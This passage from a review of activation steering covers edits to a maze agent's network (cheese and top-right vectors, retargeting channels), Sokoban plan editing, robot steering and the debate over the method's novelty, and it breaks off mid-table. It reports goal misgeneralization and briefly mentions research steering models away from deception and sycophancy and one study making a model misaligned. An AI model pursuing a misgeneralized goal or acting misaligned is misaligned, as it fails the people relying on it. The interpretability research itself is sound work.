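Mini and colleagues measured the edit's effect in 100 mazes. At the decision square, the median probability of the action leading to the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the corner rose substantially, while turning back or staying put became hardly more likely, so the edit redirected the mouse without confusing it. The probability of going for the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Other coefficients made no appreciable difference.

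They judged most of their other experiments by eye, from maps with an arrow on every square. An arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and its vertical part is the same for up minus down. If the probabilities are 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up and 0.07 for down, the arrow is (0.6, −0.04) and points almost directly right. Comparing the maps before and after an edit shows where in the maze the agent's decisions changed.

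For one such map, the researchers instead added random numbers about as large as those in the cheese vector, as a control. The arrows became short and disordered, so the cheese vector did more than disturb the network. This is a weak control, however, because random numbers disturb every part of the map, whereas the cheese vector changes mainly the area around the cheese.

A cheese vector from another maze is a better control, since it has the same kind of structure. The vector from one maze had no effect in a second maze where the cheese was somewhere else, but it worked in a third maze with different walls and the cheese in the same position. Vectors generally transferred only if the cheese in the new maze was within about two squares of its position in the old one. The vector therefore depends on where the cheese is and hardly at all on the walls.

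Adding the vector had almost no effect on the mouse's behavior. If the vector had represented a general tendency to seek cheese, adding it should have strengthened that tendency.

### The top-right vector

Alex Turner, who proposed and supervised the project, had looked for other vectors in January 2023 without success. A colleague on the project, Peli Grietzer, then noticed that the agent was more strongly drawn to the top right when a corridor reached all the way into that corner. Turner took a maze, opened such a corridor in it, and kept the mouse and the cheese where they were:

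v = h(opened maze, start) − h(original maze, start)

He then added v to the activations in the original maze. In one maze, the unedited mouse stopped in a dead end well below the corner, but with the vector it went to the corner. Mini and colleagues later confirmed across 100 mazes that adding the vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner at decision squares. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and Turner could not explain why.

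The vector's effect varied irregularly with the size of its coefficient. In the maze with the dead end, a coefficient of 0.5 had a minor effect and 1 had a strong one. Coefficients of 5 and 10 mainly made the mouse more likely to go up in the rightmost column. At 20 the behaviour broke down, and the mouse tended to move down or left wherever it was. Large steps had similarly spoiled edited faces and translations, but Turner was surprised that the agent's behaviour did not break down at a coefficient of 10.

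The top-right vector transferred between mazes more easily than the cheese vector. The vector from the maze with the dead end sent the mouse to the top-right corner of another maze, and in a third it had the more general effect of moving the mouse up, then right. But a vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a large one, probably because small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, so their top-right corner is near the centre. If so, the top-right vector also marks a place in the picture rather than representing the idea of a top-right corner.

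The researchers also combined the two vectors. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. They had thought the edits might interfere, since the network had not been trained with either. They demonstrated the combination on example mazes and reported only that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere.

Subtracting the top-right vector, like adding the cheese vector, had little effect. This matters for safety because these two edits might have corrected the agent's fault, which was going to the corner when it should have gone to the cheese. The edits that worked, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, made the fault worse. So the experiments showed that a simple vector could redirect a trained agent, but not that it could repair the agent's goal misgeneralization.

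### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The cheese vector also helped the researchers find where the network stores information about the cheese. Grietzer looked through the channels that the vector changed most visibly and found that channel 55 had positive activations at the cheese's position and negative ones elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive activations moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less likely to pursue the cheese and had no other visible effect. The researchers looked through all 128 channels and found eleven that tracked the cheese this way.

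A channel that seems to track the cheese's position might still influence the mouse for other reasons. To test this, Mini and colleagues resampled the eleven channels, replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

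Across 200 mazes, replacing these channels' values with those from another maze changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same position in both mazes, and in 40% when it was not. The channels therefore influence the decision mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position. The 40% figure understates how much the agent's decisions depend on the cheese, because the other 117 channels still came from the original maze and could carry the cheese's true position.

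A second measure gave weaker results. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every square of 30 mazes and ran the same test on eleven randomly chosen channels for comparison.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same position | Cheese in a random position |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the position of the cheese differed, as the hypothesis predicts. But replacing them also changed the agent's behaviour more than replacing the other channels did when the cheese was in the same position, where the hypothesis predicts no effect. Mini and colleagues had expected a stronger result, and suggested that they might have picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general. The average also includes many corridor squares, where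 the agent has only one sensible way to go, and these can hide large changes at the few squares where it has a choice.

### Moving the mouse with one activation

If the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, changing that channel should send the mouse to a place the researchers chose. They set a single activation in the channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5, compared with the usual value of around 0.6 at the cheese's position, and let the network continue. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation. This is the same kind of edit as switching on a unit in an image generator, but confined to one position.

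The negative activations in the channel seemed to matter little. When Mini and colleagues set everything in the channel to −0.2 except the one high value, the mouse went to the target about as before. The real cheese attracted it slightly less, presumably because the edit had erased the positive activations there.

To measure how well this retargeting worked, Mini and colleagues took the direct path from the start to a target square and multiplied the probabilities of the actions along it. Long paths would always score badly on this product, so they took its t-th root, where t is the number of steps:

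score = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the agent takes the right action at step i. For three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the score is about 0.71.

The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted each square in turn. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. These scores give the probability of a typical step, not of reaching the target. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a pause or a wrong turn about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time, about twice as often.

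Some squares were much easier to target than others. The agent already tends to go from the bottom left to the top right, and the score fell as the target moved away from that path. The score with seven of the channels edited dropped from about 0.9 for squares on the path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it, but it was still higher than the unedited agent's at every distance. One of the researchers guessed in the discussion of the post that retargeting with all eleven channels would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left of the largest mazes and 14% for the bottom right.

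Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these edits. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting the cheese and acting on it, which someone would also have to find to control the agent completely. Similarly, the CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after researchers deleted its buzzsaw direction.

### The other trained agents

These results come from a single network, which might have been unusually easy to steer, so Turner tried the cheese vector on the 14 other agents from Langosco and colleagues. Before looking at the results, he recorded an 80% probability that the method would visibly work on at least seven of them.

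Subtracting the vector turned the mouse away from the cheese in nearly all the agents, although the effect was less clean for the 14-by-14 agent. The 1-by-1 agent never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress. The 2-by-2 agent rarely did, so its result was ambiguous. Turner judged this from the maps of arrows and did not repeat the 100-maze measurement for each agent.

The check makes it unlikely that the cheese vector was an accident of one training run. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because all 15 agents had the same network design and played the same game.

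Unlike the 5-by-5 agent, the 6-by-6 agent sought the cheese more when Turner added the cheese vector in the maze he tried. Adding a cheese vector therefore does not fail in every agent.

### Hiding the cheese or removing the goal

Mini and colleagues reported that they had modified the network's goals, but a mouse might also ignore cheese because it no longer detects it. Grietzer suggested this explanation while the project was still under way. He hypothesized that subtracting the vector would signal to the later layers that there is no cheese at a certain place, and adding it would signal that there definitely is. If the network had already detected the cheese, adding the vector would give those layers no new information.

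This explanation accounts for most of the results, including why the vector transfers only to mazes with cheese in nearly the same place and why adding it usually has no effect. It also predicts that subtracting the vector should have the same effect as removing the cheese. The arrows were the same in both cases in two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, but they differed in a third, small maze. The paper concludes that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does, but "not the whole story".

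The transfer experiments are the strongest evidence against a change of goal. An edit that removed the agent's interest in cheese should work wherever the cheese is, but this one stopped working when the cheese moved more than a couple of squares. The differences in the third maze are not evidence for a change of goal either, because they could come from the error term c(s) − c(start), which is likely to be larger in a small maze, where the agent is never far from the cheese.

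A reader of the post made the same point by imagining the edit at the network's input, where subtracting the cheese's pixels would delete the cheese from the picture. The reader expected the edit to work similarly at all the layers that process the picture, and to stop working at the layer where planning begins. Turner recalled trying every layer and getting good results only at the one halfway through, but said he had not checked recently. His recollection is hard to reconcile with the algebra for the earliest layers, because the error term is zero for the pixels and should stay small for the next few layers, where each activation depends on a small part of the picture. Testing each layer systematically would help settle the question.

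Later work on a related network shows that information about the cheese is available at most layers. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a maze agent whose layers multiply two sets of activations together instead of replacing negative numbers with zero. They trained probes to tell 2,000 mazes with cheese on one particular square from 2,000 mazes without cheese. At the main output of every convolutional layer, the probes scored between 99.88% and 100% on a measure that combines missed cheese and false alarms. In the final layers, which choose the action, they scored 68% and 81%. So probes can still read the position of the cheese almost perfectly from a layer halfway through such a network, as Grietzer's hypothesis requires. But a probe cannot show whether the same layer also represents how strongly the agent tends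 to seek the cheese.

Readers raised a similar objection to the top-right vector. Suppose that the agent values going up and to the right, and also values reaching the cheese, so that its preferences are roughly

x + y + 10 × (1 if it finds the cheese, 0 if not)

where x and y are the mouse's coordinates. The two mazes behind the vector differ only in whether a corridor reaches the corner. Adding the vector would then make the agent act as if the corridor existed, and the same preferences would lead it there. This would also explain why subtraction fails, since removing a corridor that the network has not detected changes nothing.

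Another reader was not convinced, arguing that the network presumably detects the corridor to compute how attractive the top right is. If the vector changed that attraction directly, subtracting it should make the corner less attractive whether or not there was a corridor. The failure of subtraction suggests that the vector acts on an earlier step, closer to perception. The reader proposed looking for the vector at later layers, where attraction might be easier to isolate, and measuring which channels vary with the distance to the highest reachable square.

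The dispute over channel 55 was partly about the meaning of "motivation". One reader asked why the researchers called the channel part of the agent's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a target that normally moves with the cheese. On that definition, changing the target changes the motivation. They added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations, none of which looks like a desire on its own. They also had evidence that the eleven channels feed different computations. For example, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channel 55 had a much wider effect.

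The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simple operations but saw a practical difference. A false belief about the cheese has a predictable result in a simple maze, but a more capable agent makes complicated plans, so someone who changes its beliefs may not be able to predict what it will do. Editing its values, if they could be found, might give more reliable control. The researchers agreed that redirecting an advanced AI system through its beliefs was probably impractical. They were more interested in learning how training produces an agent's goals, and in new steering techniques that might result from such experiments.

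## Steering other agents and robots since 2023

Since the maze experiments, researchers have steered agents that push boxes in a puzzle game, robot arms that move toys and a robot that follows directions. Most of them found their edits differently from the maze researchers, who subtracted the activations for one picture from those for another. Their results are therefore more relevant to whether editing a network's activations can control its behavior than to the cheese vector.

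### Two follow-ups on the maze

The earlier edits that worked on the maze agent made its fault worse, by turning the mouse away from the cheese or towards the corner. Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, found an edit to the same agent that reduced the fault. Betley ran the network on two mazes that differ in the position of one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels whose activations changed. Channel 121 stood out in the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the action. The sum of its activations is large when the way to the cheese is up and usually small otherwise.

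This signal is reliable only in mazes like those in training. Betley collected large mazes with the mouse on a decision square and a total above 30 in channel 121. When the cheese was in its usual 5-by-5 region, it was nearly always up, and the mouse nearly always went that way. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, although the cheese was that way only 39% of the time. In the mazes where the cheese was not up, the way up led to the corner.

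Betley then set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the mouse rarely needs to go up. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. The edit helped in 15.7% of the mazes and did harm in 3.5%. A simple edit can therefore reduce goal misgeneralization, but Betley had chosen mazes that favored this one, and it would probably hurt a mouse whose cheese was above it. Switching off 16 channels together in one maze changed many of the mouse's choices, but it would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner.

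The other follow-up, *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried the method in a new game. It is a set of slides by Wei from the MIT PRIMES programme for school students. Wei trained agents in Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds, including one with a key and a locked door where the agent sees only part of the grid. The "key vector" is the counterpart of the cheese vector, and subtracting it should make the agent avoid the key. According to the slides, subtracting it still worked after the agent had moved, but coefficients above 10 made the results worse and small ones had little effect. The slides also list replicating the maze results in the new environment as future work, so they are weak evidence that the method carries over.

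### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent was built without a model of the game or a planning algorithm. Unlike the maze agent, it has a memory, made up of activations that it carries from one move to the next. Each of its three layers keeps 32 of these activations for every square.

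The researchers guessed that the agent might store a plan square by square, and they trained probes to find it. One probe predicted from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto a square. Another predicted in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never by computing a score for every answer k:

scoreₖ = wₖ · g

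Here g is the list of 32 activations at the square, and wₖ is a vector the probe learned. The labels came from what the agent did later in the same game. Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that read the board, so the plan came from the agent, not the probe. Giving the probes the activations of neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which suggests the agent stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

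When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes from both ends and sometimes dropped one that would not work. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

To change the plan at a square, the researchers added the probe's own vector there:

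g' = g + wₖ

Adding the vector wₖ raises the score of answer k by wₖ · wₖ, the vector's squared length. The researchers tried this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long path, and in 200 others where it could push one box to a target by a short or long route. The agent normally takes the short way. At every step, the researchers added the vector for *never* to the squares of the short way, and they added a direction vector at the start of the long way until the agent had set off along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent took the long way and still solved the level. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar length.

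| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits worked in most levels at every layer, though less often for boxes. Random vectors also succeeded fairly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the shorter route can make the agent avoid it. Their results varied widely between sets. Overly large coefficients lowered the success rate, as in the maze.

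These edits made the agent take a worse route than it otherwise would have. Hilton and colleagues had asked in 2020 whether editing could also improve an agent, and Bush and colleagues found cases where it did. They designed another 200 levels in which the agent always failed because it started by blocking a corridor with a box. With direction vectors added at one or two squares, it solved such levels. The result depended heavily on the layer. A vector for pushing the box out of the way did no better than a random one at layer 2 but worked much better at layer 3.

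### Plans, perception and goals

The cheese vector may only have stopped the rest of the network from detecting the cheese. That explanation fits Sokoban less well, because the probes' vectors represent future moves, which are not in the picture. The edited agent still solves the level, so it still detects the boxes and targets. The same 32 numbers also work at any square the researcher chooses, while the cheese vector worked only when the cheese was in nearly the same place.

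The agent never steps onto a wall, so the vector for *never* may partly mean "wall", and adding it may work by making the agent treat the short way as blocked. This explanation doesn't apply to the direction vectors. When Bush and colleagues left out the *never* vectors, success fell much more for steering the agent's path than for steering the box's route. The box levels are therefore better evidence that the edits changed a plan and not just the agent's representation of the board.

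The edited agent pursued the same goal by a longer route. The researchers changed its plan but did not try to change its goal.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) confirmed that a separately trained network of the same design also stores a plan, and found that they could edit it without probes. Many single channels hold the plan directly. If a channel for "right" has a high activation at a square, a box on that square will go right. The researchers tried to change the agent's action on 10,000 moves, using either these channels or probe vectors.

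| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, shared across the board | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe vectors | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe vectors | 20.7% |

The highest score is the least surprising, because those channels feed the layers that choose the action. The channels were hardly better than the probes for boxes but much better for the agent's own movements, although the movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included other moves. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The researchers found the same kind of channels in four more networks, which makes this one of the better replicated results on editing agents.

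They also edited the weights that extend a plan from one square to the next. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

### Robot arms and a navigation robot

A vision-language-action model is a network trained to answer questions about pictures, then trained further to output a robot's movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered two of these models through single neurons. They judged a neuron's meaning by the words that its output vector makes more likely. They grouped neurons whose words related to *slow*, *fast*, *low* or *high*, for example, and held every neuron in a group at the same value while the model ran. The method requires only the model's weights, not recordings of slow and fast robots.

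In a simulator with ten household tasks, the "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move an average of 27.73% further than the "slow" ones. The effect varied widely with the number of neurons and the value of α, and it was close to zero in the weakest comparison.

The researchers then trained the other model on a real arm, using demonstrations that varied in height or speed but weren't labeled as such. Steering with the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin to its basket along the lowest paths of any version tested, and the "slow" neurons gave the slowest movements for a toy seal. Adding words such as *low* to the instruction had less effect. The "high" and "fast" neurons changed almost nothing. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast, much as adding the cheese vector did little for a mouse that had already detected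 the cheese. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited movements while the computer recorded what the steered versions would have done, so the test doesn't show how a slowed arm would have performed the task. The researchers also warn that a group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

Steering produced a clearer gain in task success on a navigation robot. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes a vector, averaged over simulator data, that switches the robot's model from acting at once to reasoning first. At a coefficient of 0.5 the model reasoned 20% of the time, and at 4 it always did. Random vectors never raised the figure above 3%. In real rooms, the robot first ran without steering, and the researchers applied the vector when an operator saw that it had taken a wrong turn it would not correct or was going in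 circles. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. These percentages fit 16 and 32 successes in 43 trials, in which case steering turned 16 of 27 failed runs into successes. The researchers have not yet automated the detection of failures, so a person had to notice each one.

Steering can also disrupt a robot's task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), large constant coefficients often caused abrupt motions that made the task fail. The proposed remedy, CTRL-STEER, adjusts the coefficient as the robot moves. In the paper's examples, this produced the intended behaviour while still letting the robot complete its task, but steering the height of the robot's hand led to poor task completion.

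*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers a robot model towards success by pushing its activations towards those of successful runs. When steered runs succeeded, their activations stayed close to those of the average successful run from start to finish. When steered runs failed, their activations shifted only partly or drifted back. This doesn't prove that the shift caused the success, because activations also depend on what the camera sees, and a run that is going well will resemble other runs that went well.

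A robot can fail even when its network contains the information it needs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could still read how the instruction related to the scene with over 99% success. The fault lay in the later part of the network that produces movements, so changing what such a robot perceives would probably not fix it.

### Steering along a curve

Researchers had already tried curved paths instead of straight ones through the latent space of GANs. In 2026 Goodfire argued for using curved paths in other networks too, wherever the values of a concept lie on a curve. For example, a network might place the months evenly around a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). The midpoint of a straight line from January to July is (0, 0), which is equally far from all twelve months, while a path around the circle in calendar order reaches April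 at its midpoint.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the idea on a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at a late layer for each answer. The seven averages formed a rough circle in the order of the week, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve s(u) through them, where u is the position along the curve. To get from activations h₀, at position u₀, to activations h₁, at position u₁, they compared two paths, with t running from 0 to 1:

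straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

On the curved path, the model's answer moved through the days in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, words unrelated to weekdays sometimes became more likely than any single day. The researchers also added up how far the outputs along the path strayed from the model's normal outputs.

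| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Both paths begin and end at the same points, so following the curve matters only for changing Monday partway into Thursday.

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. When they steered the activations along a straight path, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination, while steering along the curved path moved it smoothly up the hill. The network does not choose the car's actions, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents.

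Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the circle of weekdays but doubted that the points between the days mean anything. Steering at a late layer changed the model's output smoothly, as before. At layer 2, the same steering had little effect near each day and a sudden effect between days, as if the model had seven separate states.

They also tested whether the points between two days on the circle represent times of day. Moving halfway from one day to the next changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. They then took the difference between the activations for late and early times, removed the part along the circle, and steered with the rest. A step of the same length in this straight direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

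Weekdays are a difficult case for the curved method because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday for the path to pass through. Gupta and colleagues left concepts that vary continuously, such as the position of a car or the speed of a robot arm, for later work.

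## How steering entered AI safety research, and whether it was new

In January 2023, Turner and his colleagues added a vector to a maze-solving agent's network to turn it, a simulated mouse, away from cheese. By May the technique had been applied to large language models, and AI safety researchers then took it up widely. Turner and his colleagues recorded much of their thinking as they worked, including dated predictions, and these records show that they tried the idea before finding most of the earlier work on it.

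### An experiment before a literature review

According to Mini and colleagues, Turner got the idea for the cheese vector from "truth vector" work. They probably meant a December 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues on finding a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers also added a "truth vector" to a language model to make its answers more truthful, but that work appeared only in June 2023, too late to be the source. If Turner did start from Burns and colleagues' paper, he was building on research on reading activations, and his own step was to subtract a direction and see what the network did.

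The team worked fast on purpose. They wrote "Who cares about a lit review" when you can try something interesting right away. The cheese vector was their first edit, and they tried it on the first network they examined. Before revealing the results, they asked forum readers to predict them, and one reader gave a 60% probability that retraining the agent would be more promising than editing it.

By the time they published in March, they had found some related research. They cited Hilton and colleagues' edits to the CoinRun agent, Subramani and colleagues' steering vectors, the work on task vectors, and experiments in which researchers edited the activations of a model of the board game Othello to change the moves it predicted. But their section on related work didn't mention word arithmetic or the smile vectors of image research, which the team discussed only in May. Turner may still have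 had *king − man + woman* in the back of his mind, since nearly everyone in machine learning has heard of it. But nothing in the record suggests that he took the method from image research.

### The algebraic value-editing conjecture

In the March post, the team proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", that simple arithmetic on activations can deeply change a range of a model's safety-relevant properties without retraining. Their example was a "niceness vector". A researcher would compute it from prompts that lead a language model to give nice answers and prompts that lead it to give answers that are not nice, then add it whenever the model runs. The team wrote that if the strong version of the conjecture were true, one could perhaps "subtract out the deception", which they considered unlikely but possible.

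The conjecture is hard to test as worded, because they did not define "deeply" or say how many properties would be enough. The cheese vector is consistent with it, but also with their more modest explanation that the method might be a neat trick that sometimes works when one obvious feature, such as the presence of cheese, affects the decision.

They hoped for more because of shard theory. A network's weights determine how it behaves in general, while its activations represent the situation it is in. If a network has several goals and the situation determines which is active, the activations must carry that information. Changing the activations should then switch one goal off and another on.

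Turner later listed three conditions that would be enough for a "be helpful" vector to work:

- The weights already contain something that produces helpful behaviour.
- Some direction in the activations engages it without disturbing the model's other abilities.
- Two inputs exist whose activations differ mainly along that direction.

He thought the big problem would be knowing which two inputs to use. He did not expect steering to replace training, because the first condition meant that steering could only bring out what the network had already learned in training.

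### Turner's predictions

Early in the project, Turner wrote down how likely he thought the method was to work in other settings. He revised the figures twice in March 2023.

| Prediction | Early in the project | 4 March | 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw edit | 70% | 40% | 60% |
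| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining | 60% | 35% | 65% |

When Turner gave language models a 60% chance, he had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes. He lowered the figure to 35% after several other vectors failed on the maze agent. Five days later he raised it to 65%, because of new results and "learning about related work in this vein". The new results may have included the top-right vector, which the team published at the end of the month. He lowered the buzzsaw prediction because he had realized that buzzsaws move around in the agent's field of view, and the method's vectors work only when the object stays in nearly the same place.

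Turner took the idea seriously very early. But his last estimate for language models was only five points above his first, and he based it partly on other people's research. He also noted that the prediction could come true without the method working "well or deeply or reliably".

A reader objected that the conjecture's name was pretentious because it referred to editing a model's values when nobody knows what values are. Turner had already begun to drop the term for the same reason, and the team was by then calling the approach "activation engineering".

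### The step to GPT-2-XL

In May 2023, Turner and four colleagues tried the method on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. To make it write about weddings, they ran it on the word "weddings" and on a blank space, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They added the difference, with a coefficient of 1, to the activations at the beginning of a new text, just before layer 16. They measured how well the model predicted sentences that GPT-4 had written about the wedding industry and about shipping. With the vector, the model predicted the wedding sentences better and the shipping sentences about as well as before. When they put the word "weddings" in front of the text instead of adding the vector, the model also got better at the wedding sentences but worse at the shipping ones, so the vector did not have the same effect as adding the word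 to the prompt.

### The steering vectors of 2022

A year earlier, Subramani and colleagues had steered a smaller version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, using vectors that they optimized to make it produce chosen sentences. Starting the optimization from different random points gave different vectors for the same sentence, but the average of these vectors also produced the sentence. This suggests that the model did not treat each vector as an arbitrary code.

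They could also change the sentiment of a sentence by adding a difference between steering vectors. So before the maze experiments began, researchers had already added vectors to a language model's activations, called them steering vectors, and used subtraction to isolate a property such as sentiment.

But Subramani and colleagues had to optimize these vectors before subtracting them, whereas Turner and colleagues recorded activations that the model computed anyway. Subramani and colleagues also added the same vector at the first position of the text or at every position, while Turner and colleagues generally added a different vector at each position their prompts covered.

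Turner and colleagues acknowledged most of this in their post on GPT-2-XL. They wrote that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to their activations, but that they were the first to do so without optimizing the vectors. In *ActAdd*, a note announcing the paper version, they again stressed that the method needs no training data apart from the contrast pair.

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* let the public try a version of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had found a combination of neurons that responds to mentions and pictures of the bridge, and strengthened it while the model ran. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked the model for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Turner then made a larger claim than he had a year earlier. He returned to the comments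 on the maze post to "claim the points" for his prediction, which he said he had made in January 2023, "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors".

Taken literally, Turner's claim is wrong. Subramani and colleagues had published their steering vectors in May 2022, eight months before his comment, and the post he was commenting on cites them. He may have meant vectors computed by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, in which case the claim is close to the one his team made in 2023.

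He also described his 60% as the probability that the technique would be a big deal for language models, but he had written that it could quickly remove or change a model's values. Golden Gate Claude is good evidence that steering can strongly affect what a model talks about. It is much weaker evidence about values, because a model's values may not have changed even if it keeps bringing up a bridge.

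### The dispute over novelty

Some readers of the GPT-2-XL post were very impressed. One called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen, but later that month ranked training on human feedback higher. Others thought the forum was celebrating an old idea.

The argument began when Dan H asked for a better discussion of related work, in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*. This was partly a misunderstanding, because a break in the formatting had made Dan H think the post's long literature review covered only two papers. DanielFilan, another commenter, pointed out that the review went on to cite Mikolov and colleagues on word vectors and four papers on image models, including White's. But the post dealt with task vectors in one sentence of a footnote, and Dan H had seen many papers in the previous year that steered models with this kind of arithmetic. Without a careful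 comparison, readers could not tell how much of the work was new.

jsteinhardt made the most detailed case. The post was more thorough than nearly everything else on the forum, jsteinhardt wrote, but most readers would not realize that other researchers had already explored similar ideas. The closest precedents were in computer vision. In language there was also research on controlling generated text, on swapping activations between runs, and on pushing activations in directions found by probes. jsteinhardt saw all of these as variations on one idea and argued that the differences between them were small:

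- A researcher can find the direction by training or by averaging, and averaging is more or less one step of training.
- A researcher can change activations or weights, and what works for one usually works for the other.
- The model can process images or text.

On this view, Turner and colleagues adapted well-explored ideas to a use that interested them, and were wrong to present the method as a new way of interacting with language models.

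The claim about averaging is easy to check for a probe. Suppose that a probe scores activations h as w · h, that y is +1 for examples with a property and −1 for examples without it, and that training minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−y w · h)). At the start w is zero, so the probe is equally unsure about every example. With two groups of equal size, one training step of size η gives

w = (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋)

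where μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' average activations. This is the difference in means, multiplied by a constant. But the argument doesn't carry over to Subramani and colleagues, the closest precedent in language models. They optimized their vectors to produce a particular text, so each step depended on all the layers after the edit and not just on the average activations.

Turner replied that task vectors, which are differences in weights, require fine-tuning. Another commenter argued that the new method was therefore orders of magnitude more efficient, since it needed only a forward pass on a tiny amount of data. The commenter added that arithmetic on weights was not new either, because users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting abilities that way since October 2022.

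Dan H accepted that the method needed less computation and asked whether it also worked less well. The commenter davidad agreed that it would be sensible to compare the two approaches on a task such as reducing toxic text. Turner was unsure how much his method would matter. He thought it might at best switch a model's priorities on and off, and at worst make only superficial changes of style, in which case task vectors would probably be more important.

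A later study made a comparison of this kind. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that fine-tunes a model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite. If θ stands for the original weights and θ₊ and θ₋ for the two fine-tuned versions, the direction is

(θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ) = θ₊ − θ₋

This method builds a contrast pair from weights instead of activations. The researchers used it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to make a model misaligned. It often generalized further than activation steering, with better control of behaviour in unfamiliar situations before it damaged the model's general abilities. So Dan H was right to ask about performance, and the result counts against jsteinhardt's view that the choice between weights and activations hardly matters.

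### Which parts were new

The critics and the authors were partly arguing about different things, because they had different precedents in mind. The table shows where the vectors in some of these experiments came from and how the researchers used them.

| Researchers | Source of the vector | What they changed with it |
|---|---|---|
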